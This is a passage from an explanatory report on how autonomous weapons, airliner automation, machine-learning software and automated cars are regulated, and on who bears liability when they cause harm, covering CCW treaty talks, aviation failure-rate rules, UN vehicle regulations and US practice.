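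The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. These stay military, unlike a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. The proposal would permit automatic defence against missiles. It would cast doubt on the invented destroyer's rule, which allowed the ship to fire at any low, fast aircraft that gave no friendly reply. It would not have protected the Tornado, because Patriot's computer had labelled the jet as a missile.

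States disagreed about the wording on human control until the end of the talks. At the March session the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a campaign group's account of the talks. But the September text includes a requirement for human judgement and control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a meeting the following week. At that meeting, Russia's delegate said that each state should decide what form the control takes, and Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

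More than 70 states backed the group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged the text a sufficient basis, but thought it understated the progress made.

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward",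 while the ICRC regretted it. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but the conference decides by consensus, so a majority cannot adopt one on its own.

### How often may an airliner's systems fail?

Aviation regulators do set numbers. For large airliners, rule 25.1309 in both the American and the European codes ties the tolerable rate of a failure to its worst effect:

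| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour in regulators' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, and perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

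No single failure in an airliner may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Each possible catastrophic failure must also have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, a limit derived from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

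Qantas 72 fits the hazardous category because the dive seriously injured 12 of the 315 people aboard. The limit would allow almost three such events in 28 million flight hours. One occurred, but a single event is weak evidence of the true rate.

Patriot far exceeded these limits in 2003. If each of the 41,000 coalition sorties exposed an aircraft to the batteries for one hour, two mistaken shootdowns amount to about 50,000 times the permitted rate for a catastrophic failure. An army could not simply adopt the aviation figure, because people can also die when a missile defence does not fire. But with a stated rate of mistaken shootdowns, commanders could compare that risk with the threat before they switch on an automatic mode.

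The calculation is only as reliable as the severity rating, which can depend on how quickly people are expected to react. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it expected pilots to react quickly. If Boeing had assumed a slower reaction, the rating would have been "catastrophic", and the rule against single failures would have excluded a design that relied on one sensor.

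Software has no failure rate of this kind, because it does not wear out and any flaw is present from the start. Regulators instead accept DO-178C, a standard that requires more thorough checks when a failure could have more severe consequences. At the strictest level, developers must trace every piece of code to a written requirement and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a function acts only when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the angle of attack is high, this takes at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. Such tests can't reveal that the requirement itself was unwise, which was the problem with MCAS.

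### Autopilots, pilots' mistakes and machine learning

Rule 25.1329 covers autopilots and autothrottles. Each pilot must have a control that quickly disconnects the autopilot, within reach of the hand that is flying, and overpowering the autopilot by force must not create a hazard. An alarm must sound when the autopilot disconnects. The system must also show its current mode and any change of mode, and a switch's position does not count as showing it. The rule took this form in 2006, long after regulators had approved the A320, the model that crashed near Strasbourg, and the Boeing 777, the model Asiana was flying.

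A newer rule, 25.1302, covers crew error more generally. Equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task and, as far as practicable, help them manage the mistakes that designers can reasonably expect. This shifts some of the responsibility from pilots to manufacturers, who can no longer respond to every mode error by recommending more training.

Neither rule lets pilots override everything. The FAA has approved Airbus's stall protection under special conditions, although a pilot can't override it with the stick. Regulators accept that a limit may be safer than the pilot's judgement if the manufacturer can show that the limit rarely activates by mistake.

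Machine learning fits these rules badly because engineers can trace a line of conventional code to a requirement, but can't do the same for any one of the millions of numbers in a trained network. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguished systems that engineers train and then freeze from systems that keep learning in service, and proposed starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. EASA's 2024 guidance covers software that assists people or works alongside them, but not software that takes over from them. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation. At that point, neither regulator had a settled method for approving a machine-learning system whose failure could destroy an airliner.

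### Cars under UN rules

Europe, Japan and many other countries approve cars under regulations that governments write together at the UN. A carmaker must satisfy an approval authority before it sells a new type of car. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h, but since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h on motorways.

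When the car reaches the limit of its operating domain, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to slow to a stop with its hazard lights on, unless a severe fault forces it to act sooner. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Drivers in experiments usually take the wheel within that time, but those in the Leeds simulator needed much longer to steer steadily again.

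No driver can help when another car suddenly cuts in, so the regulation requires the system to brake or swerve by itself. The regulation includes a model of a competent and careful driver to define which crashes the system must avoid. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, at up to 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in ahead of it at 40 km/h. The gap closes by 6.4 metres before the model driver starts braking and by about 2 metres during the braking. The regulation therefore requires the automated car to avoid a crash if the gap is longer than about 8.4 metres, or slightly more with real brakes. This is the standard of a good driver, and a computer that reacted at once could avoid the crash with a gap of little more than 2 metres.

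The driver must be able to override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. But the car may reduce or ignore input that would cause an imminent collision. The car also records when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver did so, which matters for deciding who was at fault.

Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which require the driver to keep watching the road. The car must check whether the driver is paying attention and give a warning if the driver looks away for more than about five seconds. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the car must eventually stop.

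In January 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed on draft global rules for driverless systems and sent them to its parent forum, which was due to vote in June. The rules would require a manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They do not try to list every situation a car might meet. Authorities would audit the company's safety management, check the safety case with tests on tracks and roads, and require reports once the cars were in use. This approach suits software trained by machine learning better than a fixed list of tests, but it relies on authorities having enough expertise to challenge the company's argument.

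### Cars in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. These standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection, and will cover emergency braking from the end of the decade, but none includes a test of how well a driverless car drives. NHTSA acts mainly after something has gone wrong, by investigating a defect and seeking a recall. Waymo therefore needed no federal approval for the 2025 update that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. States can require permits for driverless cars, as California does.

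Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. In April 2025 the Transportation Department announced a framework that kept the order, relaxed some of its requirements from June, and opened an exemption programme for test vehicles to American-built cars. Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, received such an exemption in August 2025. In September NHTSA announced plans to rewrite standards that assume a human driver, including those on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights.

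These changes remove obstacles to driverless cars but don't specify how safely the cars must drive. A company may apply for an exemption to sell up to 2,500 cars a year that don't meet an existing standard. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026 proposed raising that limit to 90,000 and requiring a safety case, which would bring American practice closer to the UN's draft.

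| Field | Who must show that the system is safe | Standard | Must a person be able to override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons | The armed service, to senior officials unless the weapon is exempt | "Acceptable" risk, with no number | Yes for the defensive exemption, but not for every weapon |
| Airliners | The manufacturer, to the regulator before service | Failure rates tied to severity | Yes for the autopilot, but not for every limit |
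| Cars under UN rules | The manufacturer, to an approval authority before sale | A competent and careful driver | Yes where there is a driver, except to prevent a collision |
| US cars | The manufacturer certifies itself, and NHTSA must show a defect | None for driving skill | No general requirement |

Rules most often require a human override where a trained person is already at the controls. The American emergency-braking standard, by contrast, restricts off switches.

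### Who answers for the harm?

Blaming the last person at the controls makes little sense when nobody could have acted in time, but the law can still require someone to pay. The clearest arrangement is in air travel, under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights. An airline must compensate for a passenger's death or injury, up to about $200,000 in proven losses, without any proof of fault. Above that amount, it can avoid paying only by showing that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The family does not have to work out whether a pilot, a sensor or software caused the crash, and the airline can seek compensation from the manufacturer afterwards.

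Victims of military systems have much less protection. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the law bars claims over combat even when the military hits the wrong target. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 states that people and governments cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. That principle does not identify who is responsible. Criminal law usually requires intent or serious fault, and a captain who activated a carefully tested rule may have shown neither.

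Legal responsibility for what a car does increasingly depends on who was supposed to be driving. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash and the rest to the driver, who had been using Autopilot and reaching for a dropped phone. A driverless taxi has no driver to share the blame. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A victim must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

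Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in dividing responsibility by time. While an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, and a company named in advance answers to the regulator. If the car signals that person to take over, the immunity ends after a set period, whether or not they have responded. The government plans to bring the system into force in the second half of 2027. The Delft experiments suggest that if the government set the period at ten seconds, the minimum wait in the UN lane-keeping regulation, some drivers would become responsible before they understood the traffic around them.
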